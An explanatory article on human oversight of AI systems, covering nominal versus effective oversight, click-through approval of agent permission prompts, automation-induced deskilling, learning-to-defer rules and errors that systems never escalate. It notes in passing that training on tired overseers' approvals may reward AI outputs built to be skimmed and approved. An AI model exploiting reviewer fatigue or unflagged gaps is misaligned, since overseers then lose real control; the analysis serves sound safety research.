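# Human oversight of AI that covers only the exceptions and turns into routine approval

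## Human oversight and how it can exist only on paper

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor, approve, correct or stop an automated system. Examples include a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated scan report, a remote operator who can bring a driverless car to a safe stop, and a programmer who clicks "allow" when an AI agent asks to delete a folder. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and developers and public authorities often cite it when asked whether an imperfect system is safe to use.

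The main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the central objective, while acknowledging that people also hope for accountability or better judgement in unusual cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, describes oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation. A person should catch whatever testing and technical limits miss before it does damage.

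### Forms of oversight

The usual forms of human oversight differ in when the person acts. A person may approve each decision before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human in the loop, or watch the system and intervene when something looks wrong, which they call having a human on the loop. People may also set limits in advance, such as which files an agent may touch or how large a payment it may make, and let the system run within them. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar who spoke at the seminar that Langer and colleagues report on, also counts reviewing a decision after someone has contested it, and notes that monitoring can cover every output or only a sample.

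These labels are a poor guide to how much the person can actually do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a more precise test borrowed from the theory of computation. They model the machine as a program that pauses at certain points to get an answer from an outside source, here a human, and then uses it to continue. A consultation is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and the power to halt the machine is not enough to make it one. A setup with no real queries is "trivial monitoring", in which the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. With one real query at the end, the human's answer becomes the output, while with many, the person and the machine pass the work back and forth.

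Their example is a route planner, which can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work through the trip with the driver from the start. By this test, a yes-or-no approval is trivial monitoring, even if an organisation calls it putting a human in the loop. "Trivial" refers to the computation, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. They also suspect that people in this passive position are especially prone to fatigue, lack of courage, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

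*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight. It defines control as the operational measures people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, and mostly detects and corrects failures. A clerk who must approve a payment before it leaves is part of control, while an auditor who samples last month's payments is doing oversight. In general usage, "human oversight" covers both, but the distinction is useful because an approval step is supposed to prevent failures. If the clerk approves a bad payment without reading the request, the money is gone, and the auditor can at best discover the mistake later.

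### Nominal and effective oversight

Oversight is effective when it detects and prevents a material share of the system's harmful errors. It is nominal when it exists in the procedure and the records but does not change outcomes. Manheim and Homewood describe nominal oversight as a "veneer" over an essentially automated process, with people there to check a box, and Gaube and colleagues call it an "illusion of control".

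Oversight that exists only on paper can do more harm than having no reviewer at all. M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human who absorbs responsibility when a largely automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Chiodo and colleagues add that protecting the system from blame in this way can keep a faulty one in use. Organisations may also skimp on testing because they expect a human check to catch whatever is wrong, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on automated decisions.

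Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them, which requires checking outputs the system didn't flag as doubtful. In synergy, people override bad outputs and trust good ones well enough that person and machine together do better than either alone. In many safety claims, human review is credited with error detection even though the arrangement provides only for handover.

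### What the person needs

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that a person must meet to be effective.

The person needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This might take a stop button for a factory robot, while the freedom to disregard the ranking may be enough for a tool that ranks university applicants. Someone who can only watch lacks this power, as does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. The EDPS recounts that when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

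The person also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but a reviewer who sees a command without the files it will affect, or who has a few seconds to react to a warning, may well not know enough.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, and it includes attention. Overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, for example, is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The oversight then fails even if the person has all the necessary controls and information.

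Finally, overseers need fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. People can lack these intentions without being malicious. A manager who must hire the strongest candidates and also police the fairness of the hiring tool has a conflict of roles. Staff who must file a report each time they override an output may let a bad one stand. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets prioritised the volume of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS treats it as a case where people could have intervened but had incentives to do otherwise.

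On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and anyone who also has fitting intentions is effective. A reviewer who had two seconds and no context was therefore not responsible for the harm in this sense, even if their name is on the approval. The EDPS restates the four conditions more loosely, replacing self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. This nearly repeats causal power and leaves out attention, which a long run of harmless requests wears down.

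The conditions are all matters of degree, and how much is enough remains open. Sterz and colleagues leave the question aside, and the legal working group in the seminar report of Langer and colleagues held that any threshold of "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement. The conditions are also more useful for explaining why oversight fails than for showing whether it has failed, which requires counting cases.

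### Two reviewers

Suppose an AI agent sends a reviewer 1,000 requests, of which 2 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful or wrong, is then 0.2%. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B refuses the 2 harmful requests and 30 safe ones. The approval rate is the share of all requests that a reviewer allows, and the detection rate is the share of harmful cases shown to a reviewer that they stop.

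| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Safe requests refused | 0 of 998 | 30 of 998 |
| Decisions that were right | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Approval rate | 100% | 96.8% |
| Detection rate | 0% | 100% |

Reviewer A has the higher accuracy but stopped no harmful requests. A's score comes entirely from the base rate. When 998 of 1,000 requests are safe, anyone who approves everything will be right 998 times, even without reading the requests. Reviewer B held up 15 safe requests for each harmful one stopped. B is the better reviewer if a harmful action does more than 15 times as much harm as a needless refusal. For a wiped database or a leaked medical file, the ratio is probably much higher.

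The approval rate does not show whether a reviewer can tell harmful requests from safe ones either. Someone who refused 32 requests at random would match B's 96.8% and would miss both harmful requests about 94 times in 100. A 100% approval rate is not a problem if every request was safe. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. On this view, a reviewer can refuse more often by demanding less evidence, without getting better at telling harmful requests from safe ones. Measuring that ability requires both the detection rate and the number of safe requests refused.

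The detection rate cannot be calculated from a log of approvals alone, because the log does not show which approved requests were harmful. An organisation can estimate the rate with seeded test cases, which are known errors placed among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches them.

Even a good detection rate can mislead, because it covers only the harmful cases that reach a reviewer. Imagine a system that makes 10 harmful errors, passes 5 of them to a person and lets the other 5 through. If the person stops 4, the detection rate is 80%, yet oversight has prevented only 40% of the errors. As a formula:

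share of harmful errors prevented = share that reaches a reviewer × detection rate

Either factor can fall while the procedure stays exactly as it was.

### The defence of the gaps

Which cases reach a reviewer depends heavily on who chooses them. In exception-only oversight, people see only the cases that the system or its designer has marked as too hard for the system. The system escalates a case or proposed action when it passes it to a person. Langer and colleagues describe a seminar where a working group considered a remote overseer who is responsible for a fleet of driverless vehicles but does not watch them continuously. The vehicles escalate critical situations but make time-critical decisions themselves. This arrangement is attractive because nobody can watch everything. Sterz and colleagues say that preselecting outputs can also help a reviewer, who may understand a small set of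 cases better than a large one.

A safety case that rests on this arrangement might be called a "defence of the gaps", after "God of the gaps", a label for finding evidence of God in whatever science cannot yet explain. The idea dates from nineteenth-century theology, and critics usually object that such an explanation shrinks as knowledge grows. A safeguard that relies on people to handle what the machine cannot do will also shrink as the machine improves. The writer L. M. Sacasas has used a related phrase, "human of the gaps", for attempts to locate what is essentially human in whatever machines cannot yet do. In the newsletter essay *Do Not Resign From Life*, Sacasas argues against basing human dignity on abilities that a machine may come to share.

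If anything, the comparison makes oversight of exceptions look better than it is, because scientists often know what they cannot explain, while an automated system can misjudge which cases it cannot handle.

The argument that oversight of this kind decays, and that routine approval decays with it, has five steps:

1. People get the cases that the system handles worst. These tend to be ambiguous or unusual, so the reviewer's job is hard from the start.
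2. Some errors never reach a person. A system can be wrong without registering any doubt, and then it escalates nothing. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases among the flawed assumptions about human oversight.
3. Seeing only exceptions makes people worse judges. They lose practice and any feel for the ordinary case, and, as the Harvard JOLT Digest, a law and technology publication, observes, operators disengage while a system performs well.
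4. People stop reading requests that arrive often and are nearly always harmless. The typical example is the permission prompt, a request by an AI agent that a person allow one specific action before it runs. Habituation is the automatic weakening of attention to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. Alert fatigue is the fall in response to alerts as their number, and the share that prove unimportant, rises. Both lead to click-through approval, which means approving a request without examining it.
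5. Prompts and workplaces make yes cheaper than no. Approval takes a click and the work goes on, while a refusal may call for an explanation, and Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward rapid acceptance.

Oversight therefore continues on paper while becoming less effective. Reviewers are still in place and still record approvals, but fewer of the harmful errors reach them, and they stop fewer of those that do.

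Not every step of the argument has to hold everywhere. A hospital where doctors look at every scan has no problem with unseen cases, but it may still overwhelm its staff with alerts. The remedies for these two problems conflict. The obvious way to reduce the number of requests is to let the system choose which ones people see, but that is exception-only oversight, in which errors go unseen and reviewers forget what a normal case looks like. Sending people everything lets them see ordinary cases again, but it also brings back the thousand requests of which two matter.

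## What is left for people when the rest is automated

Many automated systems follow what researchers call the left-over principle, in which engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Nobody designs the remaining work as a job. It consists of tasks that were too varied or too expensive to automate, and it changes whenever the machine changes.

The main alternative is to divide the work by comparative strengths. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what humans and machines each excel at in air traffic control. The Fitts list gave machines the repetitive, routine work and people the improvising. Its later nickname, "MABA-MABA", stands for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats people who work with algorithms, mentions a 1987 version from the US Department of Defense that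 lists reacting to unexpected, low-probability events as a human strength.

The Fitts list seems kinder to people than the left-over principle because it starts from what they do well, but both tend to produce the same job. If machines take the routine work and people take the unexpected, people end up with the exceptions. Designers also have to revise the list as machines improve, and most of the tasks they reassign go to the machine.

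### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the best-known account of what this does to people. It describes how a designer of an industrial plant or aircraft cockpit who considers the operator unreliable tries to remove them, but still leaves them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator often gets little support in doing them. Usually the operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it isn't working, take over or call someone more experienced.

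Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the expert may perform like the beginner and be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy correction. Yet people usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

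Knowledge of the process fades too. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills.

The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant. Manual operators would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly step in for an automatic system does not have that time and has to act on minimal information.

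Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible for people. Research on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring is harder still when a company has installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person. The operator then cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

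Automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training, because their operators get less practice than those at a plant with frequent alarms.

Bainbridge's paper reports no new experiment, and much of it concerns continuous control. A person who reviews insurance claims has no process to steer and no manual skill to lose, but they can still lose their knowledge of what a normal claim looks like and their sense of what the system has been doing lately. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, so a reviewer with an afternoon for each case is much better placed than a pilot with a few seconds.

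### The MABA-MABA trap

Legal scholars Crootof and colleagues explain why policymakers keep creating such jobs. In what they call the MABA-MABA trap, a policymaker worries that an algorithm is inflexible or misses context, and adds a person because people are flexible and understand context. They accept that lists of what people and machines each do well contain some truth, but object that a person and a machine working together form a new system, with problems that neither had alone.

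Pairing a person with a machine does not simply combine the strengths of both. The person can slow the machine down, or the machine can work too fast for the person to exercise the judgement they were there to provide. Automation also changes the person's work, often leaving them with tasks that people are known to do badly, such as staying vigilant. People may defer to the machine too readily, lose skill, or override its advice in biased ways. Human oversight is also somewhat circular, because it relies on people to check a system that is supposed to outperform them.

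One example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode, not knowing that this mode removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. A notice showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither of two helmsmen saw that it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system for its destroyers.

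Accidents prove that such failures happen, but they are a poor guide to how often, because few people write up the occasions when someone corrected the problem. Crootof and colleagues also note that teams of a human and a computer played better chess, at least for a time, than either did alone. They reject the assumption that adding a person is enough to bring the benefit, but they do not oppose having people in the loop.

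A person who is left only the exceptions may be out of practice when one arrives. An organisation can still cite the Fitts list to defend this arrangement, since people are supposed to be good at the unexpected, but the list describes what people can do when they are in practice.

### How the remainder changes as the system improves

Suppose an insurer's system cannot handle 1,800 of the claims it receives in a year. Five common kinds account for 200 claims each, 50 uncommon kinds for 10 each, and 300 rare kinds for one each. Developers will probably fix the common kinds first, because these cost the most and provide the most training examples. That would leave the uncommon and rare kinds, which are especially hard for algorithms because training data contain few examples of them. Crootof and colleagues call this the "long tail problem."

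| | At the start | Once the system handles the common kinds | Once it also handles the uncommon kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims left for people | 1,800 | 800 | 300 |
| Kinds of problem among them | 355 | 350 | 300 |
| Average number of claims of each kind | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Share of claims whose kind recurs that year | 83% | 63% | 0% |

Bainbridge held that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback. By the last column, every claim is the only one of its kind that year, so a reviewer has little chance to use what they learned from it. They may also never find out whether they judged it correctly.

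Real systems improve less neatly than this. An update can introduce new kinds of failure, and an organisation that trusts its system more may give it new work, so the remainder can grow again. If the insurer cuts its team from six people to one as claims fall from 1,800 to 300, the remaining reviewer handles as many claims as before, but none are repeats and there are no colleagues to ask.

A case that is hard for a machine isn't always hard for a person. Crootof and colleagues mention a driver who steers around a kangaroo at night without ever having seen one. The claim that people get the hardest cases is therefore only partly true. Many exceptions would be easy for someone who was already paying attention, but a driver who has to look up from a phone would find the kangaroo much harder to avoid.

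Automation can make the public safer even when reviewers lose skill. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a year, all of which reach a reviewer, who catches 80. A better version makes 10, but the reviewer is now out of practice and catches only 2. The number of errors that get through still falls from 20 to 8. But a safety case that assumes the reviewer still catches 80% of errors would put that number at 2.

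### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley describes an "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which people lose this awareness of the automation and whatever it controls. They then have trouble noticing a failure and working out what is going on.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. When the program failed and people had to decide for themselves, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely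 cause was the shift from actively working through a problem to passively receiving an answer.

Unlike the slow loss of skill, this can happen within a single session, and even a highly skilled person can be unfamiliar with the case in front of them.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. According to Johnson (2025), it found that higher degrees of automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but they worsen situation awareness and recovery from failure. The losses were most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Exception-only oversight is well past that point, since the machine decides every case it does not escalate.

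Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. Their objection is a good reason not to expect a performance loss of any particular size in a hospital or a control room, but it does not show that there is no loss.

Some studies in Bainbridge's review suggest that automation can help in demanding settings. In one, manual control worked better for a single simple task, but an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot reported planning less in abnormal environmental conditions but more during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because they no longer had to fly at the same time.

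*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores intermediate levels of automation, which are meant to keep the operator involved by splitting a task between person and machine. Exception-only oversight instead gives the person all of a few cases and no part of the rest, so they lack the involvement in ordinary cases that could maintain their situation awareness.

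### Losing skill: the colonoscopy studies

Much of the direct evidence on whether AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools can mark possible polyps on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Because the rate includes patients who have no adenomas, it can fall either because doctors miss more adenomas or because their patients have fewer.

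*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool was switched on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after its introduction. In these examinations, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in roughly the three months before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

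AI may not have caused the fall. The study compares two periods without a control group. In the middle of the second period, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres could then take more people from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection of the bowel took.

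Other figures from the study are also reasons for caution. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. Either the tool did not make up for the lost skill or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The fall in detection without AI was 15.1 percentage points among the five female doctors but only 2.9 among the 14 men, and the men's fall could be due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination to 0.063. If the doctors did lose skill, they seem to have become worse mainly at finding the less dangerous growths.

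The closest follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

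| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. After it was turned off, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting point, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the less experienced doctors' patients. Of the six experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse.

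Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A real loss might therefore be temporary. The two studies also used different measures, and one that ignores polyps under 5 millimetres could miss a loss limited to small growths. The number of advanced adenomas found in Poland held steady, which hints that any loss there was of roughly that kind. The Norwegian result is also imprecise and, for the experienced doctors, is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the Polish one.

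Taishi Okumura and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). They studied three years of examinations at a single Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination units. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve. But over three years, ordinary learning could hide some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one.

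Skill loss from medical AI is therefore plausible but unsettled. These studies also tested a milder arrangement than exception-only oversight, because the doctors still examined every patient themselves, with or without markings on the screen, and so kept seeing ordinary cases. Taking those cases away would probably erode their skills more, but the colonoscopy results cannot show how much.

### Whether overseeing degrades the overseer

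*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sums up its thesis as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who rely on an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, doubt a claim or work through a problem, but they need those habits to supervise it. Someone who learns a task with an agent from the start may never acquire them. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan to predict what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

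Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later approvals even less careful.

Much of the evidence this position paper cites concerns people who use AI rather than people who oversee it. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That is weak evidence that someone who checks an agent's work will get worse at checking. The roles overlap, since the person who gives an agent a task is often the one who must approve its actions. But a full-time reviewer who reads each case closely may well keep skills that a user who delegates would lose.

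### Adaptation, specialisation and practice

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, often partway through a long plan. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) is more hopeful about human flexibility, calling it an "indispensable asset", and says few of the usual safety measures would work without it.

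People adapt, but not always in ways that help oversight. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the night shift ran the process by hand unless managers were present, which would have kept the operators in practice. The developers who trust any code that passes its tests have adapted by checking less.

People may also redirect their skills instead of losing them. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps might give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about the growths they find. This could be a good trade, but van de Sande and colleagues accept that it becomes unsafe if institutions do not preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent or misleading. An exception reviewer's role is to provide those abilities.

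Specialists might gain skill from a steady supply of hard cases, as Bainbridge's operators did from frequent alarms. Pooling would help, because if ten insurers like the one above sent their rare claims to a single team, it would see each rare kind about ten times a year instead of once. The team would still have to find out which of its decisions were right, and it would need to know what an ordinary claim looks like. Today's specialists may have learned that by handling ordinary claims, but if a machine now handles those, their successors will start with the exceptions.

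Practice without the machine can preserve some skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators where that is impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule work with the AI switched off. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, though, so training has to teach general strategies as well as specific responses.

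It is unclear how much practice is enough. Doctors did nearly half of the examinations in the later Polish period without AI, so if the fall was real, that much unaided work did not prevent it. In Japan, the split was similar but there was no decline. The Norwegian results do not rule out that doctors lose some skill while they use AI and recover it once they stop.

Practice may do less for situation awareness. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis experiment with 30 participants, varied the share of time they worked under automation from none to all. That share had little effect on their situation awareness compared with the level of automation, meaning how person and machine divided the work while automation was on. A reviewer who handles ordinary claims every Friday may stay good at judging them, but when an unusual claim arrives on Tuesday,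 they still won't know how the system has been treating similar claims it never sent them.

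## Choosing which cases reach a person

Reviewers who see only the exceptions may lose skill and context, but they can spend their limited time on cases where they can change the outcome instead of confirming correct decisions, which prevents no harm.

Selecting which cases people review can save them a lot of work. Heat and wind, as well as animals, trigger wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, so about seven in ten pictures are empty. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) built a system that filters out the empty pictures and sends people only those it is unsure about, which are about 1% of the total. They estimated that checking a month's pictures by hand would take 302 hours, while checking only the uncertain ones would take at most 3.

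Selection can also improve accuracy. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of the pictures, and the model was right on 97.2%. A perfect selector, which always made the better choice between the volunteer's answer and the model's, would have reached 99.4%.

### The rule for passing on a case

Researchers call this problem learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train a model that either decides a case or leaves it to an expert. The underlying rule is to pass on a case when

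machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of review

Expected loss is the harm a wrong decision would do multiplied by the chance that the decision is wrong. Review adds its own burden, including the reviewer's time and any delay. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) assigns a total penalty of α + β if the expert is wrong and β if the expert is right, so α represents the harm of an error and β the burden of asking. If the machine's errors also carry a penalty of α, the machine should pass a case to the person when its own chance of error exceeds the person's by more than β/α.

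Suppose a wrong decision on an insurance claim costs £1,000 and a review costs £20. A review is then worthwhile only if the reviewer's chance of error is more than 2 percentage points lower than the machine's. If the machine has an 8% chance of error on a claim and the reviewer 3%, a £20 review prevents £50 of expected loss, so the machine should pass the claim on. If the machine has a 40% chance of error and the reviewer 45%, the machine should decide the claim itself, even though the claim is much harder.

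Many systems use a simpler rule and send a person any case where the machine's confidence falls below a threshold. This can waste reviewers' time because it ignores whether a person would do better. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) notes that earlier research showed such thresholds are suboptimal.

If all errors are equally harmful and review takes no time or money, the full rule simplifies to deferring when the person is more likely to be right than the machine's best answer, as *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains. A person can outperform even an excellent model by having information the model doesn't have, which *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) calls "side information". For example, a doctor who has spoken to the patient has side information that a program reading the scan lacks.

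The rule depends on accurate estimates. The system has to identify the cases it handles poorly, and people have to perform as well as the designer expects on the cases they receive. Each review also has to take roughly the same effort when many cases arrive at once.

### Evidence that selection can work

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

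*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 randomly assigned women. The detection figures below come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

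| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do. Specificity was equal in the two groups, so the AI group found more cancers without raising more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. This range met the trial's main aim of ruling out a 20% increase.

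In MASAI, though, a radiologist still read every mammogram and the AI chose which ones got a second reader, so the trial did not test exception-only oversight. Some of the benefit may also have come from the AI's help with detection.

Norwegian data suggest what might happen without that first reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the program to past examinations. The version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If people had read only the examinations with that score, nobody would have looked at the other 12.9%. With a newer version, that share fell to 6.5%.

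Both the older and newer versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. Some of the rest may not have been visible yet, but the update mainly helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues offer another argument for dividing up the work. They had professional radiologists assess cases with and without AI predictions, and the predictions did not reliably improve diagnoses. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

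A later experiment on online fact-checking by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), found a similar result. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites this work for the finding that people make less effort when AI predictions are confident. Asking someone to confirm those predictions may therefore add little, which supports reviewing exceptions.

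### Errors the system does not flag

An unflagged error is a wrong decision that the system makes without passing the case to a person. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. It flags 500 cases for review, and these contain 120 of the errors. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the flagged cases.

| | Cases | Errors | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 120 | 96 |
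| Not flagged | 9,500 | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 96 |

The overall catch rate is the share of errors flagged times the reviewer's detection rate, or 60% × 80% = 48%. Even a perfect reviewer would miss the 80 errors that were not flagged.

The flags are still very useful. A random selection of 500 cases would contain only about 10 errors, so the flags make the reviewer's time 12 times as productive. But a better reviewer could raise the number of errors stopped from 96 to at most 120. If the system instead flagged 90% of its errors, the current reviewer would stop 144.

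The remaining 80 errors are hard to find because they make up less than 1% of the unflagged cases. A random check of 500 unflagged cases would find about four errors.

The Serengeti system had a much larger gap. Out of about 150,000 test images, it sent 1,297 to people. The model was right about 57.7% of these and 97.8% of the rest. There were therefore roughly 550 errors among the images people would see and 3,300 among those they would not, so only about one error in seven would have reached a person. The model kept most of its errors because it kept so many images, partly because Bondi and colleagues had chosen to send people only about 1% of them to save labour.

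### How well AI models recognise their own errors

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Poor calibration is often fixable. If a model is consistently overconfident, an organisation that knows the model's true error rates can send more cases to people by raising the confidence required to skip human review. This doesn't work if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, because then no threshold will separate them.

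Current models tend to be overconfident, but their confidence is often somewhat informative. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, its estimated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%).

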